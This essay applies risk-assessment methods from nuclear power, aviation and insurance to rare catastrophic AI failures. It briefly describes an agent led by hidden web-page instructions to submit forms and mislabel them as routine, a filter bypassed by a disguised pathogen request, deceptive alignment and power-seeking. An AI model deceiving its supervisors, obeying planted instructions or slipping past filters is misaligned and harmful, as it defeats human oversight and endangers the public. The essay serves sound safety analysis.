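# Governing rare, catastrophic AI failures with methods from other safety-critical industries

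## Why rare catastrophic failures need their own methods

Much of safety engineering relies on counting failures. A railway records its signal faults, or a hospital its infections, then looks for the causes of the most common ones, addresses them, and checks the next year's figures to see whether the fixes worked. This method suits failures that are frequent enough to count and mild enough that people can learn from the first few.

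A rare catastrophic failure causes very large harm and happens so seldom that experience gives little or no data on it. The meltdown of a nuclear reactor is the standard example, and an AI model that guided someone through making a pathogen would be another. The first event may already be intolerable, so the people responsible have to judge the danger before it happens. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, attributed this demand to the growing size of industrial installations. Larger installations could cause larger accidents, so operators had to demonstrate a very low probability of accident before society would let the installations run. Analysts therefore needed models of very rare conditions as well as normal ones. Nuclear power and aviation have faced this demand for decades, and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI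 models, now face it too.

### Hazard, failure, scenario and harm

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of teaching slides, counts a system state as a hazard if it will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to someone in a rowboat and to a passenger on the Queen Elizabeth, but the passenger's risk is small because the liner is a safeguard. Harm is the damage, such as deaths, injuries or ruined property. A scenario is a causal path from a hazard to a harm, described step by step.

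Engineers often use "failure" to mean that a part has stopped doing its job, but a system can do harm while every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals, which was normal but not covered in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. For catastrophes, failure therefore has to mean dangerous behaviour of the whole system, whether or not a part broke.

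*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI scenario that fits these terms. A company releases a language model behind an automated filter. A malicious user disguises a request for a laboratory protocol, the filter passes it, the human override comes too late, and the user gets step-by-step instructions for a novel pathogen. The hazard is a model that can produce these instructions behind an imperfect barrier. The malicious user is part of the surroundings, and the harm, if the later steps succeed, is an epidemic. Most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure only what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues object that an ability is only a source of risk, and that estimating how many people would be hurt from a test score requires a scenario connecting the two.

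### The three questions

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer is a table in which each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole table:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

To draw the risk curve, an analyst sorts the rows by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting with the worst row. The curve shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. The popular formula "probability times consequence" reduces the curve to one number, so it gives an unlikely disaster the same score as a likely nuisance, though the two are "clearly not the same thing at all". Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that an average loss cannot guide a decision maker who gives extra weight to the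 extremes.

The second question is hard to answer for events that have never happened. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the measurable result of repeated trials, from probability, a number that expresses someone's state of knowledge. They use frequency only to calibrate the probability scale. If a basket holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower. The same person can be exactly that confident about an event that will occur once or never. Probabilities are meant for handling a lack of data, so a lack of data is no reason to avoid them.

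### Known, unknown and unlisted

The value of a failure-rate estimate depends on the evidence behind it, and sometimes that evidence is a count of past failures. Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) gives the example of champagne production. Nobody can predict which bottles will burst in the cellar, but the share that burst is nearly constant, so the producer treats the loss as a regular cost, like wages. An AI developer can likewise measure how often a safety filter wrongly blocks harmless questions. The filter handles millions of requests, so staff can estimate its error rate from a sample, and ordinary safety work is enough to manage these errors.

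Battery overheating on Boeing's 787 airliner was a known event with an unknown frequency. Engineers knew that a lithium-ion battery could overheat and vent, and during certification they estimated that this would happen less than once in ten million flight hours. The Japan Transport Safety Board counted three overheating events in under 250,000 hours. At the estimated rate, the expected number was 0.025, and the chance of three or more was about 1 in 400,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The Board also noted that the fault tree in the safety assessment, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of causes, did not assess how heat might spread. The disguised pathogen request is an AI case of the same kind. Analysts can describe the scenario, but they have no data on how many people would try it, how many would get past the filter, or how many would then succeed in a laboratory.

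Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. There is no group of sufficiently similar cases to count, so the manufacturer makes an estimate, and perhaps a second estimate of how good the first one is. Knight thought that treating the result as an objective probability was "meaningless and fatally misleading". Kaplan and Garrick agree with him that the number is not based on a frequency, but disagree about whether to write a degree of belief in the same notation as a count. Writing it down lets other people compare and dispute it. It still lacks the authority of a count, and the 787 estimate was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred even though it concerned a physical part that engineers could put on a test bench.

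Some events are missing from every list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas describe how Washington state's car ferries once came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car moving with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and the crews had to wait for tow trucks. A ferry operator would probably not have foreseen this. For AI, we can name only the type of event. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call it emergent functionality: abilities or behaviours that appear unexpectedly as models become more competent, and that nobody had thought to test for.

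Under deep uncertainty, nobody can settle the probabilities, or even the list of possible events. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term more broadly, to include disagreement about how the system works and how to value the outcomes. Much of the pathogen case also falls under deep uncertainty. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in such conditions. Kaplan and Garrick would add a row called "other" to the table and ask what probability it deserves, given that nothing in it has happened yet. The row is a useful reminder that the list may be incomplete, but its probability will be little better than a guess until someone has searched hard for what belongs in it.

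Someone often knows about a danger before it causes a catastrophe. In *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, Judge, Elahi and colleagues use the phrase "unknown knowns" for facts that one group holds and the decision makers lack or ignore. The Japanese parliament's investigators concluded that the Fukushima plant's operator and regulators could and should have foreseen the 2011 meltdown, although people often call it unforeseeable.

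### What a short record hides

Some invented figures show why the rare case can dominate. Suppose an industry has 20 small accidents a year, each killing one person, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills 100,000. The expected deaths per year are:

- from small accidents, 20 × 1 = 20
- from the catastrophe, 1/1,000 × 100,000 = 100

Ten years of records are unlikely to give an accurate estimate of expected harm, because five sixths of that harm comes from an event that has probably never happened. There is about a 99% chance that no catastrophe will occur in those ten years, and the recorded average will then be 20 deaths a year, a sixth of the true expectation of 120. In the other 1% of cases, the average will be more than 10,000 deaths a year, over 80 times too high.

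Managers judged on the accident record also have an incentive to prioritize the wrong work. They can make their figures look twice as good by halving the small accidents, which saves ten lives a year. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would save fifty a year in expectation, but would almost certainly leave the figures unchanged. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is no higher than 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 years without one, with nothing important changing in the meantime.

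Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when the probability of a loss falls so slowly with its size that a few of the largest events make up much of the total. The invented industry is a crude version, with only one size of disaster. In a real industry the sizes vary, and the next disaster can be worse than any so far. People close to the work can still be reassured by the absence of a catastrophe. Several near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, preceded the 2010 blowout of BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico. Paté-Cornell writes that the crew hoped the well, which had not yet failed catastrophically, would not do so on their watch.

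Even the expected figure of 100 deaths a year understates the catastrophe, because a country can treat and bury 100 people in a year far more easily than 100,000 in a week. Hendrycks and Mazeika account for this by dividing risk by the ability to cope, and they think that ability may be zero after a loss of control over a powerful AI system. They accept no level of reliability as sufficient for a catastrophe that would permanently curtail humanity's prospects, since the first such event would also be the last. They want developers to keep cutting its probability by further factors of ten, though how much to spend on each reduction is a separate question.

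### The AI failures at issue

Many AI faults, such as wrong answers and unfair decisions about loans or welfare, can do serious harm but happen often enough for people to count and correct them. The failures that need other methods are AI help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, loss of control of autonomous systems, and failures in critical infrastructure.

Misuse is the easiest to describe. Besides the pathogen case, Touzet and colleagues describe a cyber scenario as a chain of yes-or-no steps. It starts when a developer releases a model that can create highly convincing phishing schemes but lacks sufficient safeguards. The next steps are whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical national infrastructure. Depending on the answers, the result is a minor disruption or a widespread failure of the power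 grid.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI agent, a system that acts over many steps without waiting for instructions. Touzet and colleagues list rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment among the possible causes. In deceptive alignment, a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, perhaps because its training rewarded outputs that fooled human reviewers. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that a capable agent has a reason to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. They called these hazards speculative in 2022, before companies had widely deployed autonomous agents.

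Infrastructure can fail without an attacker or a system pursuing the wrong goal. In August 2019, a lightning strike in England set off a power cut that affected over a million users and disrupted railways, hospitals, water supplies and airports. In Judge and colleagues' account, which does not involve AI, many small generators had joined the network over the previous decade, but some operating practices still dated from a more centralised grid. The combined loss of these generators may have exceeded that of the two large power stations that shut down. An AI controller would be another change of this kind, and would be harder to inspect.

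Engineers can analyse an aircraft's engines, wings, navigation and other parts separately and then combine the results, although Leveson and Thomas find that this already works less well for aircraft full of software. This approach is harder to apply to a trained model because an optimisation procedure produces the model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers to fit data, so its developers have no blueprint that links a given piece to a given behaviour.

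### Formal and tacit assessment

Mature industries combine two ways of judging such dangers. Formal risk assessment follows a written method whose steps another person can check. Examples are the table of scenarios and the fault tree for the 787 battery, where investigators could identify the missing item because someone had drawn the tree. Tacit risk assessment is judgement based on skill and experience that the assessor cannot fully put into rules or numbers. Knight compared it to recalling a forgotten name, where the person remembers the name but can say very little about how.

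Safety-critical industries rely heavily on tacit judgement in their daily work. Rasmussen found that experienced operators in familiar situations seldom reason from a full analysis, and instead choose among actions they know from practice. Even in nuclear plants they depart from written instructions, often for sensible reasons of workload and timing that the writer could not foresee. The sociologist John Downer goes further and credits aviation's safety more to long experience with slowly changing designs than to calculations. Paté-Cornell, who favours quantitative methods, grants that surgeons and pilots can use their training and experience to handle even new problems. But she objects that unaided judgement compares risks badly and tends to overlook dependencies, such as a single flood that disables both the main pump and its backup.

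Where data are scarce, the probabilities in a formal analysis come largely from experts, so its exact-looking figures may rest on the same intuitions the analysis was supposed to check. A surgeon's intuition is good partly because patients recover or fail to recover within days, many times a year, but nobody has had that kind of practice with a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

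## Finding out what could go wrong

Analysts can estimate the risk only of scenarios they have identified, so safety engineers have developed procedures for identifying them. These procedures differ mainly in where the search begins. A small invented example can show what each one finds and misses.

A health charity gives an AI agent live internet access and asks it to record how long patients wait for appointments at 200 clinics. The agent may open any page on a clinic's public booking site. It should never book anything, so a software filter holds every form the agent tries to send until a human supervisor approves or rejects it. The charity's main worry is that the agent will take appointments away from patients.

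### Starting from a failure

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers make a table of a system's parts, listing the ways each part can fail, the effect of each failure and how anyone would notice. Many teams also score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to rank the rows. One row for the charity would cover a filter that crashes and lets everything through. The supervisor might not notice, because an empty approval queue looks normal. The remedy is a filter that blocks all traffic when it crashes. FMEA examines single parts thoroughly, but because engineers consider them one at a time, they can easily overlook harm that takes two failures together.

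A fault tree handles combinations. The analyst writes the disaster at the top and works backwards, asking what would have to happen to produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. In the charity's tree, the agent takes appointments from patients if both of these happen:

- The agent tries to send a booking form, because it misinterprets the task OR because it follows instructions that someone has hidden in a web page.
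- The form gets through, because the filter has crashed OR because the supervisor approves it by mistake.

Two causes on each branch give four combinations that lead to the disaster. Engineers call these minimal cut sets and look for changes that prevent as many of them as possible. They also look for common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason. Here, a hidden instruction might lead the agent to send a form and label it as routine, which would make the supervisor's mistake more likely. The two branches would then give less protection than they appear to.

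An event tree runs forwards from a single starting event, such as the agent trying to send a form. It branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the filter holds the form, whether the supervisor rejects it, and whether the clinic's staff spot the false booking. Analysts can then give each branch a probability. Touzet and colleagues describe a cyberattack in this way, as a chain of yes-or-no steps. An event tree shows how a small event can grow into a large one, but only for starting events that somebody has named.

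A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at a central event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Safeguards appear as barriers across the lines that connect them to the event. Staff can quickly see which barrier they are responsible for. Because the diagram is so simple, however, two barriers can look independent when they run on the same server.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered all four methods for a study of AI agents working inside an AI company, but decided against them. They objected that these methods trace harm to parts that fail, and so miss dangers that arise from how working parts interact. Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties also assume a definite trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have. For instance, the charity's supervisor might spend a little less time on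 each approval every month until the check stopped working, without any single event having caused it.

### Starting from control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that Leveson and Thomas set out in their handbook. It is based on the idea that accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it out of a dangerous state, whether or not anything has broken.

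First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the charity, the loss is that patients miss care, and the hazard is that the agent takes up appointments. The analysts then restate the hazard as a design rule that the agent must not take up appointments.

Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what can give commands to whom and what information comes back. The supervisor can start the agent, pause it, and approve or reject its forms. The agent can open pages and send forms. The clinics' sites return pages to the agent, and the filter passes held forms to the supervisor.

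The third step is the search for unsafe control actions. The analysts take every command in the diagram and ask when it would be dangerous:

- if nobody gives it
- if somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances
- if it comes too early, too late or out of order
- if it stops too soon or goes on too long

Asking when "send a form" would be dangerous leads back to the false bookings already in the fault tree, but asking the same about "open a page" can reveal a new hazard. Someone who knows booking software might answer that many sites reserve a slot for 20 minutes for whoever opens its page, so that two patients do not compete for it. An agent that opens the page of every free slot at 200 clinics, and returns every 15 minutes for fresh figures, would keep every slot reserved, leaving none available to patients.

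In the fourth step, the analysts work out why this could happen. The designers classed opening a page as reading, so the filter lets it through, as specified. The supervisor sees only the forms that the filter holds, and it holds none. The clinics' software also works as its makers intended. The patients lose their appointments even though every part works, much as the Mars Polar Lander crashed with its sensors and software behaving as designed. The charity could prevent this by limiting how often the agent opens pages, by showing the supervisor all of the agent's traffic, or by asking the clinics for the figures.

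The fault tree omits this hazard, although it starts from the same disaster. An analyst could add it but would have to think of it first, and a search for failures gives no reason to examine a filter that is working. STPA requires analysts to ask how each command could be unsafe, but answering that question in this case depended on having someone in the room who knew how clinics take bookings.

The method has other limits. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case analysis, so a team can finish with a long list of hazards and no indication of which are likely. Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts working from the same documents to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods and add that the written steps at least let other people see and dispute the choices.

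There is some evidence that the effort is worthwhile. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a frontier AI system and concluded that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. Mylius also cites a pilot outside frontier AI, in which two Google engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google judged in hindsight that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They found that delays in monitoring can make a sound intervention useless, and that ordinary variation in how people work can gradually weaken safeguards. Without inside access, they could not tell how far any real company has these problems.

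### Starting from what the model can do

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to distrust fault trees for AI. Besides being hard to divide into parts, an AI system may cause harm in a way that no analyst included in the tree. The paper compares analysing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

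Their alternative is aspect-oriented hazard analysis, in which assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's aspects and look for hazards related to each one. The main headings are capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge (what it knows about), affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of society it could affect. The charity's assessors might write down "opens thousands of pages an hour", "knows how booking sites work", "has live web access" and "health care". Reading these entries together, they could ask whether the system might crowd out patients, even if nobody had pictured a broken filter or drawn a control diagram.

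The assessors then trace causal paths in both directions, from an aspect of the system to a harm in society and from a harm back to an aspect. They record their assumptions and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands rather than exact figures. The taxonomy is meant to stop them from assessing only widely discussed dangers, but it cannot make the search complete. Ten entries under each of the four headings would give 10,000 combinations, so assessors have to sample and may miss a serious hazard. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety.

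### Dark speculation

All of these procedures begin with a description of a system. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose writing stories about catastrophes instead, and having insurance specialists estimate the likelihood and cost of each one. They contrast AI with medicine, where regulators assessing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient, and mainly need to learn how often the drug causes it. Frontier AI has no comparable catalogue of harms.

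People tend to rely on history to judge what could go wrong, assuming that the past contains every harm that could occur and that nothing worse is possible. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, a name they take from the writer Nassim Taleb. A town makes this mistake if it builds its flood wall only as high as the highest flood on record.

They divide catastrophes into three groups: those people have observed, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. A writer can move an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and it joins the observed group if it then happens, but events never move the other way. In terms of Kaplan and Garrick's table, the writer takes the event out of the "other" row and gives it its own row.

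The work proceeds in rounds. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a detailed story about one possible catastrophe. Underwriters, who judge and price risks for insurers, estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for catastrophes that have happened. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the story, and starts the next story.

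A usable story names the people and machines involved and connects their actions in a causal chain. It should also contain a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people. A turning point comes when the terrorist questions the model, because if somebody is monitoring such questions, the security services can check laboratories before the attack. People can use a story like this to find a defence even if they don't trust its numbers.

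The writers have to imagine the worst that could happen. The underwriters work independently of them and can judge that outcome very improbable.

### The loss model

Carpenter and colleagues represent catastrophic losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Both the number of catastrophes in a period and the size of each loss are random. Catastrophes occur at a constant average rate, and one catastrophe does not make the next more or less likely. The total loss is the sum of the losses from all the catastrophes in the period. If λ is the average number of catastrophes per year and ξ is the average loss from each, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ.

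Their estimator, the "process-knowable risk estimate", adds the observed and imagined catastrophes together:

expected yearly loss = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

For observed events, λ is the number of catastrophes divided by the years of observation, and ξ is their average cost. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both numbers. If there are several kinds of catastrophe, the analyst calculates a term for each and adds them up. The calculation leaves out unimagined events, which nobody can estimate, and harms that build up gradually. Leaving out gradual harms matters for AI because some accounts of losing control involve no sudden event.

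The paper compares this estimator with an analyst who relies on history and notices an imagined risk only with probability π. On average, the analyst's estimate differs from the estimator's by (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where λ and ξ describe the imagined events, so the analyst's estimate is lower on average whenever π is below 1.

Suppose, for example, that observed kinds of catastrophe cost $30 million a year on average, and underwriters judge that an imagined kind has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. The imagined kind adds an expected $100 million a year, so the estimator gives $130 million. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing the imagined risk would on average estimate 30 + 0.2 × 100 = $50 million, which is $80 million lower. This analyst would also underestimate how widely losses could vary. The gap is largest in the early rounds and shrinks if the analyst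 gradually learns about the imagined risks from other sources.

The comparison measures the analyst's "bias" against the paper's own estimator, so it does not establish which of the two is closer to the truth. Suppose the real chance of the imagined catastrophe is 1 in 5,000 a year, which makes the true expected loss $40 million. The estimator is then $90 million too high, while the history-only analyst is off by only $10 million. To rule out such cases on average, the model assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average zero, so they make the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. Nobody has shown that underwriters' errors average zero for AI catastrophes.

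Other assumptions are easier to relax. Attacks often come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness, and one disaster can set off another, but the authors expect a more complicated model could allow for this. A harder problem is that the exercise itself may change which events occur. Malicious people could learn from the published stories, and a misaligned AI system, one whose aims differ from its developers', might choose an action that no story covers. The authors suggest keeping some stories private, which would make it harder for outsiders to check them.

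### The terrorism exercise

The US government already runs something similar. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government pays most of the very large losses. Insurers normally learn about a risk from past claims, but there have been too few large attacks for that. So every year since 2017, the Treasury has described an imaginary attack and required insurers to calculate what they would have to pay. In one scenario, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta.

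The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists hijack a cargo jet and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, damaging eleven data centres. At the same moment, they attack a large cloud provider with malware. The form specifies the coordinates of the explosion, the percentage of property damage at each distance and the share of workers killed. It also specifies that a quarter of cloud services return after 18 hours and the last quarter after seven days.

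The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts insurers' combined estimates for Ashburn at about $14.6 billion, compared with about $1.5 billion for the previous year's scenario, an attack on Newark, New Jersey. Nearly nine tenths of the Ashburn total falls under cyber policies. The cloud outage would cost insurers far more than the explosion, though a reader of the scenario would probably picture the explosion first. The figures cover only insured losses, and the Treasury does not ask small insurers for estimates.

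*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposed that the US government run an equivalent exercise for AI. Organisations such as RAND already hold war games about loss of control, but these do not produce systematic estimates of the total damage. Insurers employ statisticians and are used to making such estimates with money at stake. The government can also compel them to take part. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond to the terrorism exercise, and there may have been more than 700 of them in 2017. By comparison, 57 underwriting firms joined the scenario exercises at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The terrorism programme's outlays are only $4 million to $7 million a year.

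Carpenter and colleagues recognise that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off other catastrophes, which might make it too large for this format. They reply that much of the damage would be of kinds insurers already study, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. The terrorism exercise has also covered very large events, including an attack on nuclear plants with losses above $240 billion. Their reply is convincing for an AI-assisted cyberattack, because a cloud outage costs about the same whoever causes it. It is much weaker for a permanent loss of control over a powerful AI system, because insurers would have no policies or past claims to estimate the damage from.

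The precedent is itself temporary. The programme expires at the end of 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. By late September 2026, both chambers of Congress had approved seven-year extensions but still had to settle their differences, according to Rosanes's *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026).

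### Vivid stories and inflated fear

One objection to writing disaster scenarios is that they will frighten people. Details make a scenario more convincing, even though each one makes it less probable. A caesium bomb on a particular Atlanta street corner at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday is far less likely than a caesium bomb somewhere in the United States, but a regulator who has just read the Atlanta scenario might still delay a useful technology because of it.

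The authors reply that underwriting would have the opposite effect. Because the underwriters did not write the scenario, they can examine it sceptically and assign a very low frequency to an implausible catastrophe. The public would then see a terrifying scenario with its estimated frequency, whereas today it often sees only the scenario. Carpenter and colleagues also warn regulators against the crude rule of imposing the strictest controls whenever someone can imagine the end of the world.

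In their own model, this reply depends on how anxious the underwriters are. If they are as anxious as the writers, one exaggerated estimate can push the total past the point at which a regulator would prohibit or delay AI, and an analyst who ignored the story would have done better. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one. In the favourable case, underwriters lower their estimate of the frequency as the calamity in the story grows. The paper assumes this behaviour without explaining where it comes from.

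The terrorism exercise provides little evidence on this point, because the Treasury asks insurers only what the attack would cost, not how likely it is. Insurers have had ten years of practice at estimating the cost (ξ) of hypothetical attacks, but the reply to the objection depends on their ability to estimate likelihood (λ). An AI version of the exercise would have to ask for both, and the underwriters' skill at estimating likelihood would be untested.

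## Estimating how likely and how large the harm is

Once analysts have a list of scenarios, they need to estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The standard method in nuclear power is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Wisakanto and colleagues note that PRA first became prominent in aerospace, during the Apollo programme. Analysts split each scenario into steps, estimate a probability for each step, and combine the results across many scenarios.

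### How the calculation works

For example, analysts studying a hypothetical nuclear plant begin with an initiating event, a disturbance to normal operation that requires the safeguards to respond. They choose a loss of grid power, which happens about once every 20 years at plants like this one. Nuclear fuel gives off heat even after the reactor shuts down, so the plant must keep pumping water through the core, and most of its pumps need electricity.

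Next, the analysts draw an event tree. The path to a damaged core has three failures on it:

- The backup generators fail, given that the grid is down (1 in 100).
- A pump that runs on the reactor's own steam fails, given that the generators have failed (1 in 20).
- The crew fail to restore power in time, given that the pump has failed too (1 in 4).

The frequency of core damage by this path is 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/4, or once in 160,000 years. The three branch figures are conditional probabilities, so each must reflect how the safeguard performs in the situation where the plant would need it. The steam pump might work 99 times in 100 on an ordinary test day but only 19 times in 20 after the event that stopped the generators. Analysts often calculate a branch's probability with a fault tree, which combines the failure rates of valves, switches and other parts. They repeat the calculation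 for every initiating event on their list and add up the frequencies.

A damaged core may hurt nobody outside the plant if the containment building holds. Analysts therefore estimate how often the building would leak, how far the wind would carry the radioactive material, and how many people would fall ill or have to move. These estimates fill in the damage column of Kaplan and Garrick's table.

Finally, they put a range around the answer. Suppose they are 90% confident that each of the four inputs is right to within a factor of three. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values and records the result, then repeats this many thousands of times. If the errors are independent, some inputs will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. If the inputs also follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, which nuclear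 analysts often use, the 90% range for the answer is about a factor of nine either way, from once in 18,000 years to once in 1.4 million. If one over-optimistic engineer supplied all four figures, the errors will not cancel, and the answer could be wrong by a factor of 81.

### The nuclear record

*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, by the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, describes how US nuclear regulators came to need probability estimates. Regulators used to argue that a plant's physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that the melted core of a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that a meltdown was sufficiently improbable, which meant estimating its probability.

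The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated the risk of reactor accidents in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was useful but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

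Two months later, half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began when pumps stopped and a relief valve stuck open, and it became serious because operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the study team had found that smaller faults like these contributed more to the risk. The study's ranking of causes had been more useful than its overall risk estimate. PRA later became a foundation of nuclear regulation, and the NRC now uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage.

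Whether the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right depends on how one counts. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so at that rate there should have been about one core melt.

| What to count | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors with severe core damage (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
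| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The five reactors, plus smaller fuel melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Severe core damage in the United States only | 1 | about 1 in 5,000 |

Every count is higher than the study's central prediction, but only the count of eight exceeds its upper bound. Defenders object that the study team analysed two American designs, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building. On the American record alone, the expected number of core melts was about 0.25 and the chance of at least one was about 22%, so seeing one is not very surprising. Critics reply that if each accident is excluded because its cause was special, nobody can learn from any of them. Operators also changed their plants after Three Mile Island, so the early and late years should not really be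 averaged together. After seven decades of commercial operation, the data suggest that the 1975 figure was several times too low for the world as a whole, but they are still too sparse to show whether it was too low for any one design.

### Safeguards that fail together

The choice between three accidents and one at Fukushima comes from a problem that affects every PRA. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1 dangerous case in 100. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same case is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause that defeats all three at once. The joint figure becomes

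0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.0005

This is about 5 in 10,000, or 500 times worse. Almost all of this risk comes from the shared cause, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. Cutting the shared part from 5% to 1% would make the system about five times less likely to fail.

Engineers have a strong reason to assume that parts fail independently. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that they can then multiply the parts' failure rates and claim reliability far beyond anything they could measure. If two independent parts each fail 1 time in 10,000, the chance of both failing is 1 in 100 million, which engineers can calculate without further laboratory tests. American aviation rules require an airliner's critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can check that directly.

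The assumption has failed in several ways. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat readings of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1989, an engine exploded on a DC-10 and disabled all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid. In 1996, on the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, the main guidance computer and its spare were running the same software. They shut down within milliseconds of each other because of a number too large for the software to handle.

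Fukushima Daiichi had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the grid connection, the available generators started. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later, with waves of around 14 metres, more than twice the height the designers had allowed for. Most of the generators stood in basements and flooded. Two air-cooled ones in a separate building survived, but the water had ruined the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the individual generators would have got a tiny probability of losing so many, because that calculation assumes they fail independently and ignores the chance that one flood disables many of them at once.

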